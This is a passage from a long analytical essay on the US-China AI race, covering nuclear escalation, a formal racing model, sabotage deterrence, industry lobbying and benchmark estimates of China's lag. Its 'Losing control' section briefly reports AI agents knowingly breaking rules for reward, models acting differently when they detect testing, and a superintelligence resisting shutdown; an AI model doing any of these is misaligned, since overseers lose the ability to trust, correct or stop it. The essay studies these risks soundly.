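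Kreps's argument depends on the race being visible as well as fast. She assumes governments could see roughly how well rival models perform and how much compute went into them. But a race gives both sides reasons to hide this information, and she concedes that a country may put itself at a disadvantage if it opens up and its rival doesn't. She also expected full AGI to take another 15 to 30 years. On that estimate, even a much faster race would leave a decade or so of the uncertainty she fears.

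### Pressure to automate nuclear decisions

Faster weapons leave less time to decide how to respond. A government that expects to lose its command centres in the first minutes of a war may be tempted to let a computer order retaliation. Rendall and colleagues point out that the Soviet Union built such a system, known as "dead hand", and think the idea would appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground. Several nuclear powers have given assurances that humans will stay in charge, and the American and Chinese presidents agreed on this in 2024, but it is less clear that every nuclear power would keep humans in charge.

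A war could also start by accident even if no computer had authority over nuclear weapons. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who contributed to the RAND collection, calls this a "flash war", after the stock market's flash crash of 2010. One side's automated defences react to something, the other side's systems react in turn, and much damage is done before anyone understands what is happening.

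Leaders might also trust bad advice from AI. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) reported that specialists brought together by RAND worried that commanders might launch an attack because someone had fed false information to their AI assistants. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite 2024 experiments by Rivera and colleagues in which language models showed a worrying tendency to escalate. Those models are now old, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that developers might train an AI adviser to be steadier than a frightened president.

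AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* links the fear that AI will start a nuclear war to decades of film and television, and notes that scores of research projects on the subject have drawn millions of dollars in grants. Rendall and colleagues hold a view close to the title's, worrying mostly about people who hand decisions to machines or rely on them too heavily in a crisis.

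### Preventive war and the nuclear deterrent

In the most extreme case, a country might attack to stop its rival from reaching superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt this would happen. Many policymakers regard superintelligence as science fiction, destroying an AI programme might not be feasible, and both leading countries have nuclear weapons. They still don't rule it out, because the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and because a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, where a crisis could begin for other reasons.

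In his essay in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon thinks there would be little to prevent, because a nuclear-armed state can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. The United States can't safely invade North Korea, despite having a far larger economy. AI would change this only if it enabled either a strike that destroyed every enemy weapon or a nearly perfect defence.

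Horowitz and Aschenbrenner disagreed about whether submarines can stay hidden, but Fearon's argument doesn't require that they can. Even if submarines could be found, the attacker would have to find and hit them, along with mobile launchers, bombers and buried stockpiles, at almost the same moment, in an operation nobody can rehearse. Suppose there were 200 targets and the attacker had a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the chances were independent, the attacker would destroy all 200 only about 13% of the time. The defender could make the job harder by adding decoys, choosing routes at random, or disconnecting its command systems from outside networks.

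A perfect missile shield would not be enough either, because a bomb doesn't have to arrive on a missile. Fearon suggests that a desperate state could smuggle in small devices along drug-trafficking routes or release underwater drones near a port. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences.

He concludes that getting to AGI first wouldn't bring a military advantage that would justify either an all-out race or an attack on a rival's laboratories. He makes an exception for territory that a nuclear state doesn't consider vital. For example, better targeting might help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan.

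Rendall and colleagues answer that unjustified fears of a first strike could still make states quick to launch in a crisis. This is a good reply, because Fearon himself expects states to respond to any weakening of their deterrents, and some of the responses he describes are alarming, including bombs hidden in foreign cities and missiles that nobody can contact after launch. He has a strong case that deterrence would survive in the end, but it doesn't show that the years in which each side is rebuilding its deterrent would be safe.

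They also say that people guessing whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas guessing how humans could defeat them. This is less persuasive because it applies to any claim about superintelligence, including the claim that racing towards it is unwise. Fearon, who anticipated this argument, says that if AI can do anything physics allows, there is no way to prepare for it, and racing to acquire it makes no sense either, since nobody could trust their own government with such powers.

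### Losing control

The third risk depends on four premises. Developers don't yet know how to make advanced AI reliably do what they intend. Building it with little regard for safety is faster. A race rewards whoever is faster. And people couldn't simply switch off a misaligned system that was far more intelligent than they are, because almost any goal would give it a reason to stay on.

There is already some evidence for the first premise. Rendall and colleagues argue that AI systems knowingly break rules to get a reward, citing August 2026 investigations into a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents. Frontier models can also often tell when someone is testing them, and sometimes behave differently as a result. There is necessarily much less evidence about superintelligence. In a 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers put the chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043 at 50% or higher,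 but this measures opinion, and an AI that seeks power might not get it.

People who favour racing reasonably answer that safety researchers need powerful models to study, so stopping progress would also stop much of their work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that a test showing that a model is dangerous is useful only if the developer is willing to stop. Speed also gives researchers less time to learn from each generation of models, half as long if a generation lasts six months instead of a year. And alignment wouldn't deal with every danger, since a perfectly obedient AI could still help someone seize power.

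Brundage found signs in 2025 that competition was making companies less careful. The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all said that the company might relax its safeguards if others did. External testing of new models typically took days or weeks, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. Brundage accepts that better procedures explain part of the change. These companies also compete mostly with each other, so his evidence shows that competition makes them less careful, but not that China is the cause. A government's decision to accept less safety in order to compete would be more closely linked to international rivalry. Hegseth made that choice if he meant "imperfect alignment" in the sense AI researchers use.

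### A model of two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how far competition could push rational teams to cut safety precautions when several are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between zero and some maximum, then chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins.

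After that, only the winner's safety matters. If the winner chose 0.7, there is a 70% chance that its AI works and a 30% chance of disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. The value a team places on a rival's success depends on a number called enmity. At enmity 0, a rival's success is worth as much to the team as its own, and at enmity 1 it is as bad as a disaster. Each team chooses the safety level that serves it best, given the others' choices.

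Suppose two teams have enmity 1 and skills that can range from 0 to 2. Team A has a skill of 1.2 and team B has 0.9. Team A wins in every case, but the danger depends on what the teams know.

| What the teams know | A's safety level | Chance of disaster in this race | Average over all possible skill levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill, including their own | 1.0 | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own skill | 0.6 | 40% | 33% |
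| Both teams' skill | 0.3 | 70% | 42% |

Teams that know nothing each expect an even chance of winning. Cutting safety by 0.1 would raise that chance by about five percentage points, but it would also add a 10% risk of disaster in the half of cases the team would have won anyway. These effects cancel out, so neither team cuts safety.

When teams know only their own skill, each sets its safety level at half its skill. A less skilled team takes more risk because it knows it is unlikely to win by being careful.

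When both teams know everything, A can see that it is only 0.3 ahead. B gets nothing if A succeeds, so B would take almost any risk to win. If A chose a safety level above 0.3, B could beat it by dropping its own precautions, so A goes no higher. More information makes the race more dangerous because the leader learns how far it must cut safety to stay ahead.

A large lead reverses the result. If A had a skill of 1.8 and B had 0.6, A would take every precaution if it knew both figures, but would accept a 10% risk if it knew only its own. This partly supports Aschenbrenner's view that a comfortable lead gives a country time to be careful, but he still has to explain how a country gets such a lead without first going through a close race.

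Reducing enmity to 0.5 lowers the average risk of disaster from 33% to 19% when teams know only their own skill, and from 42% to 23% when they also know their rivals' skill. Adding competitors usually raises the risk. Five teams at enmity 1 face a 60% chance of disaster even when they know nothing about anyone's skill, including their own. This matters when several American companies are racing one another as well as China.

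These percentages are not forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that real teams would have only vague information, would dislike some rivals more than others, and would adjust as they went. The model assumes that any gain in safety means an equal loss of speed. Its teams cannot steal a rival's work, attack a data centre or sign an agreement. The model also leaves out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory, although some Cold War slogans suggest that such people exist.

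The result is compatible with Kreps's view that rivals should know more about each other. She is worried about wars that begin with a misjudgement, which the model does not include, and better information could make war less likely while making an accident more likely. Armstrong and colleagues also argue that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust that would reduce enmity.

### Whether to hold back

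Advocates of racing usually assume that a country should race no matter what its rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put that view into a payoff table, then revised the numbers to reflect their own arguments.

| What happens | Value to a country, according to advocates of racing | Value after the revision |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries hold back | 3 | 5 |
| It races alone | 4 | 3 |
| Both countries race | 2 | 1 |
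| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 |

With the original numbers, a country always does better by racing. It gets 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if its rival races. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. With the revised numbers, a country does best to hold back if its rival holds back and race if its rival races. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare.

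The revision shows that whether holding back is wise depends on trust. On these numbers, a country does better by holding back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will do the same. That threshold is only an illustration, because the numbers are meant to show only an order of preference.

The answer changes mainly because the value of mutual restraint rises to 5, which assumes that cooperation would succeed. The danger of racing lowers the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1, but that is still above 0, so a country that expects its rival to race should race too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention in a footnote that a disaster such as human extinction might be worse than a rival's victory. If a race made such a disaster likely enough, a country should hold back even while its rival raced ahead. Their case would then depend on the probability of the disaster,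 which nobody knows, rather than on trust.

### Deterrence by sabotage

A country that holds back still needs an answer to a rival that doesn't. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, who had chaired the national security commission on AI, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, proposed one in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They called it mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction. They argued that a rival's superintelligence project threatens a state whether or not the rival keeps control of it. Each state therefore has reason to threaten to disable such a project, first by covert sabotage, then by open cyberattack, and as a last resort by physical attack. If every state expects this response, none will try to build superintelligence alone.

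For deterrence to work, each side has to know when the other has gone too far. The main objection in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) is that reliable observation is harder than Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang allow. *Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about superintelligence, compares the plan with an older proposal for an international agreement whose members would be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. Both plans assume that outsiders can recognise dangerous progress and stop it in time. A dangerous project could go ahead if they missed the signs, while a false alarm could start a war.

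Wildeford is also sceptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain how the plan could fail. Companies may get much better at resisting hackers. If cyberattacks and sabotage stopped working, the only threat left would be missiles, and a government might fire them at a data centre because it wrongly believed a secret project was inside. Deterrence would probably also be temporary, because as algorithms and chips improve, developers will need fewer giant data centres, which are the easiest targets to find. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't reject the plan altogether, because a delay of a few years could be valuable and a race might carry just as great a risk of nuclear war.

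Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND (2025) criticised the proposal in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, calling threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* responds that a state seeking total dominance is the aggressor, and that its rivals are defending themselves. That may be a fair moral point, but it doesn't make the threat safe, because a government whose data centre has just been blown up is unlikely to accept that the attack was defensive.

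Iran has already targeted some data centres with drones, according to Clancy and Naugle. It is not known to have done so to stop anyone from building superintelligence, and neither leading AI power has tried such an attack on the other. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes relying on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. His approach would be less likely to start a war by mistake, but each government would still need a way to verify the other's restraint.

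## The case that the race is exaggerated by those who benefit from it

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the risks of AI at the University of Cambridge, argues that the story of a US-China race for global dominance began as a fiction and in significant ways still is one. In the 2025 paper where he wrote this, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, he added that many of the people who promote the story stand to gain from investments or looser rules. His argument challenges the debate over whether to race, in which people mostly assume that a race exists or soon could.

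Critics who hold this view can accept that China is interested in AI. They dispute the stronger claim that both governments are racing to build AGI and that whoever gets there first will win everything. They think American companies and officials spread this claim because it is useful to them, and that it could eventually lead both governments to behave as it describes.

### What companies ask for

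Three publications together collect many cases of companies citing rivalry with China, or America's lead, to get something they wanted. In April 2026 Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors published *When the Chips Are Down*, a study of technology companies as power brokers. One co-author, a journalist, set out much of its argument in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a Transformer article that draws on advertisements, congressional testimony, company submissions, government contracts, political donations and interviews with China specialists. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, used similar public documents in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*.

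| Who | What they wanted | The argument |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, 2018 | To keep the company in one piece | His notes for a Senate hearing warned that a break-up would strengthen Chinese companies |
| Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm, 2024 | To defeat SB 1047, a Californian bill requiring safety tests before a powerful model's release | A website it paid for warned that the bill would let China take the lead |
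| OpenAI, 2025 | Faster data-centre building, fewer state rules and freer use of copyrighted training data | Its submission to the White House mentioned China more than 30 times |
| Anthropic | Tighter controls on chip exports | Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that China could overtake America economically and militarily |
| Nvidia | Looser controls on chip exports | It said America wins by sharing its technology with the world |

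Nvidia wants to sell chips to China and Anthropic wants to withhold them, but both say their policy would preserve the American lead in AI. Each position suits the company's business, since Nvidia sells chips and Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers who would buy them. Both companies may be sincere. But if the same goal can justify opposite policies, officials learn very little about whether a policy would work from hearing that it is needed to beat China.

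Military contractors had a more direct interest. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, and Palantir, which made similar arguments, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The companies benefited from military spending on AI, but these figures don't show that the Pentagon would have bought less if nobody had mentioned China.

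The investor Marc Andreessen has offered more direct evidence that the argument works. According to Responsible Statecraft, he said that policymakers who start a conversation in favour of regulating AI change their tone when he brings up China. He may overrate his own persuasiveness. The same article quotes the journalist Shakeel Hashim as saying that experienced lobbyists talk about China a lot because it works. Hashim edits Transformer and co-wrote *When the Chips Are Down*, so his comment adds little independent support to that study.

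Technology companies also cited the AI race with China to oppose antitrust rules, as the AI Now Institute's *US China AI race* describes, but the Biden administration went ahead with an executive order promoting competition.

The critics have interests of their own. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close links to Anthropic. The foundation also funded two of the think tanks that the article credits with shaping Biden's approach to China.

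### The Regulation Sacrifice

Abiri focuses more on what the idea of a race is used to justify than on whether the race exists. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that the national security benefit of every extra month of speed outweighs any risk that oversight would remove. A government that believes this will try to win first and write the rules later. Senator Ted Cruz made this argument in 2025, saying that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to burden developers with European-style regulation. That year the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, whose supporters said America would otherwise lose to China. The ban did not become law.

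Abiri argues that sacrificing oversight for speed makes sense only if three things are true. The lead a country gains by skipping oversight must last. Oversight must slow developers down enough to matter. And reaching advanced AI first must improve a country's security more than rushing harms it.

On the first point, he cites a public leaderboard where people compare models' answers. The best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power and attracted nearly twelve times as much private AI investment in 2024. These figures are a good reason to doubt that money and chips guarantee a lasting lead. But they are almost two years old, and a leaderboard based on which answer people prefer may miss differences in harder skills such as hacking or scientific research.

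His evidence on the second point comes mostly from other industries. Britain's financial regulator let companies test products under supervision, which cut the average approval time by 40%. After Congress reformed the American drug regulator's review process, the median time to review a new medicine fell from 26.6 months to about 10. These cases show that governments can make regulation much faster, but ten months would still be a long wait for an AI company.

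An example from China is even more awkward for Abiri. He reports that the Chinese company Baidu had to hold back its chatbot for about six months while regulators assessed it, which shows, as he intends, that Americans are wrong to imagine that Chinese developers face no rules. But six months is close to some estimates of the entire American lead, and a delay uses up more of a lead when the lead is short. Abiri's answer is that a country shouldn't accept permanent risks in exchange for an advantage that will disappear within months. That may be right, but it means that much of his case rests on the third point, the security costs.

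Abiri groups those harms by when they would arrive. Cyberattacks and mass-produced disinformation come first, and would spread more easily without rules on disclosure and liability. Biological weapons come next. He expects frontier models to be able to guide modestly funded groups through making a pathogen more dangerous, ordering the DNA and spreading the result. If governments drop safety tests for models and checks on DNA orders, fewer people will be able to stop these groups. In the long run, companies competing to build AGI could release systems that nobody can control. Because AI spreads quickly, he thinks a country that skips safeguards to get ahead will soon give its rivals the same dangerous abilities.

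Abiri's argument is persuasive about the safeguards he names but much less so about regulation in general. Many of the rules that companies have opposed by citing competition with China concern copyright, privacy or antitrust, and dropping them wouldn't help anyone make a weapon. Some officials who want to win the race have also not wanted to drop the safeguards that matter most. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which Abiri uses as an example of deregulation, also called for stricter checks on DNA orders.

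### How talk of a race could start one

In a 2018 paper, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished the risks of talking about an AI race from the risks of actually having one. They argued that even if nobody is racing, the talk can discourage cooperation and careful public debate, and can help start a real race. Their argument was conceptual, and they did not try to measure how much the language had changed any government's decisions.

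American talk of a race may weaken the push for AI safety rules in China. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out in July 2025. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant had complained that the plan's opening claim, that the United States was in a race for global dominance, made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. If such people lose influence, China will regulate less, and Americans will have better grounds for saying that China isn't holding back.

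Actions can have the same effect as words. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which Washington restricts technology, Beijing looks for ways to pressure Washington, and each responds to the other's last step. Abiri also sees a milder version of the Regulation Sacrifice in China, where regulators dropped a plan to license all generative AI services in advance in 2023 but kept security assessments and strict content controls.

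But the order of events suggests that Silicon Valley didn't invent the rivalry. By Transformer's own account, American fears of losing a race began in 2017, after China published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Xi Jinping told senior officials in October 2018 to seize the high ground in core AI technologies, four years before the United States imposed its broad chip controls. American rhetoric didn't create China's ambition, though it may have hardened Chinese policy since then.

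If the prophecy of a race is self-fulfilling, the race becomes real, and showing that lobbyists exaggerated it in 2018 or 2025 won't end it. That may not have happened yet. Rendall and colleagues see nothing so far like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they point out that Washington has allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Those sales would be hard to explain if the US government believed that everything depended on reaching AGI first.

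### The order Trump postponed

It is usually hard to trace a remark about China to a decision about a particular rule. An exception came on 21 May 2026, when President Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. Officials had drafted it after Anthropic developed Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company limited its release. Under the order, companies could choose to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 90 days before release. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the draft stated that it did not authorise compulsory licensing.

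The White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some invited executives were already on their way to Washington. Explaining the decision, Trump said that the United States was leading China and everyone else, and that he didn't want to do "anything that's going to get in the way of that lead" (Freifeld, Godoy and colleagues, 2026, *Trump delays AI order over concerns about China race*).

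David Sacks, who had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in March, had called him that morning and reportedly warned that voluntary reviews could turn into a licensing system, slow American companies and hand China the lead. According to Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, who both run companies that build advanced models, made similar calls. The industry was divided, since Anthropic and OpenAI had said they favoured the reviews.

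Trump signed a revised order on 2 June that was nearly identical to the leaked draft (Pompilio, 2026, *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*). The one significant change was a shorter review period, cut from 90 days to 30, according to *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* (LaCasse). The companies that objected had therefore gained a twelve-day delay and a shorter review, but they hadn't stopped the policy.

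Even in this case, the argument about China may not have changed Trump's mind. One source told reporters that Trump "just hates regulation". Sacks also worried that a future president might make the reviews compulsory, a concern unrelated to China. A president may also listen to three rich and powerful supporters whatever reasons they give. University of Georgia's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, a reposted news report, says that senior aides then persuaded him that the administration couldn't put off a framework forever. It is hard to see why that would have worked if the lead over China had been his only concern.

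By September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, along with leaders at Google, had switched to supporting a coordinated slowdown in AI development. Trump refused because he saw AI as a contest with China. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, reports that Trump and his allies dismissed the companies' safety concerns as overblown or self-serving. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that officials talk about a race simply because AI companies want them to. Either Trump believes in the race, or he has his own political reasons for invoking it.

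### Whether the claim could still be true

Companies that lobby on AI can benefit from warning about China. Their lobbying record is a reason to check what they say, but it doesn't prove them wrong.

Chinese documents give some grounds for concern that don't depend on American lobbyists. In 2025 Gao Wen, a prominent Chinese computer scientist, wrote in the Communist Party's newspaper that AI was a "strategic commanding height for competition among major powers". In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), David Edelman, a former White House official, says that Americans mostly use the race to justify policies after the fact, but that the idea is "more baked into the dynamic in China". These sources show that influential people in China see AI as a field of great-power competition, but not that China is trying to reach AGI first.

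American officials may also have classified intelligence that supports their fears. Biden's advisers, who could read it, reportedly talked about China even more in private than in public, which suggests that they were sincere. But officials who read intelligence don't always find that it supports the companies' claims. Transformer recounts a *New Yorker* report that Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, asked such officials in 2017 for billions in public money for OpenAI, saying that China already had an "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that the claim was just a sales pitch.

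Declassifying some of the government's older assessments would help outsiders judge the charge that industry invented the race. The charge would be much weaker if analysts had described a Chinese push for AGI before companies began lobbying about it, and much stronger if the assessments mostly repeated what companies had told them. Notes of the May 2026 calls could also show whether anyone had estimated how much ground the United States would lose from a 90-day review, or whether 30 days was just a compromise.

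Another test is whether companies keep saying the same things about China when their interests change. Zuckerberg jogged around Tiananmen Square in 2016 while he was courting the Chinese government. Two years later, facing regulation at home, he warned senators about Chinese competitors, which looks opportunistic. On the other hand, OpenAI and Anthropic have recently supported a state AI safety bill in Illinois, according to Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* (2026), although the industry had long argued that state laws would hold America back. The two companies may have decided that similar state laws are tolerable, or that the race was never close enough for a safety law to lose it.

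## Whether China is competing for the same thing, and how large the gap is

China aims to lead the world in AI by 2030. That could mean building AGI first or running the world's most automated factories, and an American government might react very differently to each.

### What the Chinese government wants

Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI. As evidence, he cited the 2017 New Generation AI Development Plan and the more recent AI Plus initiative, which both concentrate on using AI in manufacturing, health care, scientific research, education and government services. The current five-year plan prioritises "embodied AI", which operates robots and other machines. China does have what Chan calls a "Manhattan Project-like program", but its purpose is to make chips without foreign help.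 In the five-year plan, Chinese leaders called for "extraordinary measures" to get past American controls, especially on chips.

American intelligence agencies describe a more direct challenge. Their annual threat assessment of 18 March 2026 called China "the most capable competitor" to the United States in AI, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). The next day Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that Beijing "aims to displace the US as the global AI leader by 2030", according to New Kerala's *China Aims for AI Supremacy by 2030, Builds Military for Taiwan Option* (2026). The March 2025 assessment had already described the same aim, according to a report carried by Dawn, and the 2030 date matches the one in China's 2017 plan.

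Chan and the agencies disagree less than they seem to, because a government can hope to displace the United States by using AI better, without trying to build AGI. The two views seem to conflict when Americans take "global AI leader" to mean "first to AGI", but Gabbard didn't say that.

People who expect China to race for AGI rely more on what its companies are doing. Dario Amodei has argued that if American labs slow down by more than their current lead, projects associated with the Communist Party will pull ahead. Qian quotes this passage in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* to dispute the fears behind it. Chan accepts that DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's leading developers, talk about achieving AGI. If one of them came close, the government might change its priorities quickly.

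It is also hard to tell whether China lacks interest in AGI or lacks the chips to pursue it. Chan attributes the Chinese emphasis on cheap, efficient models partly to government policy and partly to a shortage of compute and capital. A government that can't get enough chips to compete for AGI has good reason to focus its plans on other goals. His reading would be better supported if China had plenty of chips and still used most of them in factories and hospitals.

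The Chinese armed forces' own goal is "intelligentized" warfare, a term military writers use for wars in which AI speeds up reconnaissance, targeting and command. The government said in its 2019 defence white paper that such warfare was on the horizon. An army could fight this way with systems far short of AGI, so the goal is consistent with both Chan's account and the agencies'.

If the contest is mainly about diffusion, nobody knows for certain who is ahead. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* compares three surveys with conflicting results. In one from July 2024, 83% of Chinese organisations said they used generative AI, compared with 65% of American ones. A McKinsey survey from March 2025 found almost no difference. In November 2025, Microsoft estimated that 26.3% of working-age Americans and 15.4% of working-age Chinese used AI. Because China's population is much larger, those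 rates would still mean about 150 million Chinese users and 58 million American ones.

China's lead is clearest in factories, where it had about two million industrial robots in 2024, more than five times as many as the United States. But many factory robots only repeat a fixed movement, so the figure is better evidence of China's readiness to use AI in manufacturing than of how much it already does.

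### How many months behind

The gap between the two countries' best models is easier to measure, though estimates still vary widely. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) appeared the day after the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced its Kimi K3 model in July. Until then, American AI leaders and policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. Four months later, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that China's lag might grow to nine months.

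The usual way to measure the gap is to find the American model that a new Chinese model matches and count the months between their releases. The research group Epoch AI does this with an index that combines many benchmarks, or standard tests of what a model can do. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, has used its own set of tests, first on DeepSeek's V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026) and then on GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai (CAISI, *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, 2026).

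Some estimates of the gap are available only second-hand. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* includes one from Britain's AI Security Institute, and Heffernan's *United States vs China* (2026) includes another from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports a range given by David Sacks.

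| Date | Whose estimate | How far behind China is | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to December 2025 | Epoch AI | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Index of many benchmarks |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek, as interpreted by CAISI | About 2 months | Benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report |
| May 2026 | CAISI | About 8 months | DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields |
| June 2026 | David Sacks, quoted by Axios | 6 to 9 months | No method reported |
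| July 2026 | CAISI | About 6 months overall, 4 in cyber skills | GLM-5.2 against earlier American models |
| By July 2026 | UK AI Security Institute, cited by The Decoder | 4 to 7 months | Open models only |
| October 2026 | Institute for Progress, cited by Heffernan | About 6.5 months | Epoch AI's index and training compute |
| November 2026 | Ahmed | 3 to 6 months, possibly growing to 9 | Chip shortages and a crackdown on distillation |

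DeepSeek and CAISI both assessed DeepSeek's V4 Pro, but their estimates of how far it trails the frontier differ by six months, mainly because they used different tests. CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance and included two that developers were unlikely to have trained on. The gap is very small in competition mathematics, where V4 Pro scored 97% on one test and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%, so a developer that reports mostly mathematics results will look close to the frontier. The gap is much larger on PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model must rewrite a program in a different programming language. V4 Pro scored 44% on it and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

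CAISI combined its results using a method from educational testing, treating models as students and tasks as exam questions. In this method, a model's odds of solving a task depend only on its estimated ability minus the task's estimated difficulty. CAISI estimated V4 Pro's ability at 800 points and GPT-5.5's at 1,260, on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. If V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should have about a 93% chance.

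CAISI's estimate also depends on choices such as giving all five fields equal weight, and a different weighting would give a different number of months. It is also not neutral, since its parent agency, NIST, describes it as part of the effort to advance American leadership in AI. In its favour, CAISI explained its method and checked its set-up by reproducing one of DeepSeek's own scores.

Moonshot's results for Kimi K3 raise the same problem. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, and the newer Fable 5 on 12. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind the best American models at hacking. The two institutes gave each model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The strongest models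 used about 20 of the flaws to run arbitrary code, and Kimi K3 did so with none.

Percentage estimates of the gap need more care. The Next Web (2026) reported Stanford University's finding that the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7% in March. Like the figures Abiri cites, this one is based on which answers people prefer, and it represents a lead of 39 points on scores of about 1,500. The scale's zero point is arbitrary, so adding 1,000 points to every model's score would cut the gap to 1.6% without changing any model. A 39-point lead means that people would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time.

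Bloomberg Intelligence's October figure of 3% compares DeepSeek's score of 81.1 with Anthropic's 83.4 on the LiveBench benchmark. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) puts the gap earlier in the year at 15%, so the Chinese improvement on that test is real. But a test may no longer show how far apart the leading models are on harder work when they all answer most of its questions correctly.

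The American lead will also look smaller in an estimate made just after a Chinese release than in one made just before it. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one index in July but ninth by mid-September, after several American companies released new models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

Nearly all these figures also leave out models that companies do not make generally available. CAISI's July tests did include one, Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview. It scored 57% on the test of exploiting browser flaws, compared with 41% for the best generally available American model in the comparison and 21% for GLM-5.2. The true American lead may therefore be longer than the lead among generally available models, unless Chinese companies are holding back equally strong models.

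China has an advantage on cost. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model closest to it in ability and price, on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI compared costs. A company that wants to process a million invoices may care more about cost than about who is ahead on the hardest problems.

Six to eight months is probably the best estimate of the gap for models that outsiders can test. The agreement among sources is weaker than it looks because the Institute for Progress and Ahmed both used Epoch AI's index. Ahmed's article puts Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. But in a May 2026 comparison, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had been only four months behind the best closed ones since January. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, so the gap may have narrowed early in the year.

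A more exact estimate of the gap might not change American policy much. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would have to be before it could safely slow down, and nobody had a clear answer.

### Whether chip controls slow China

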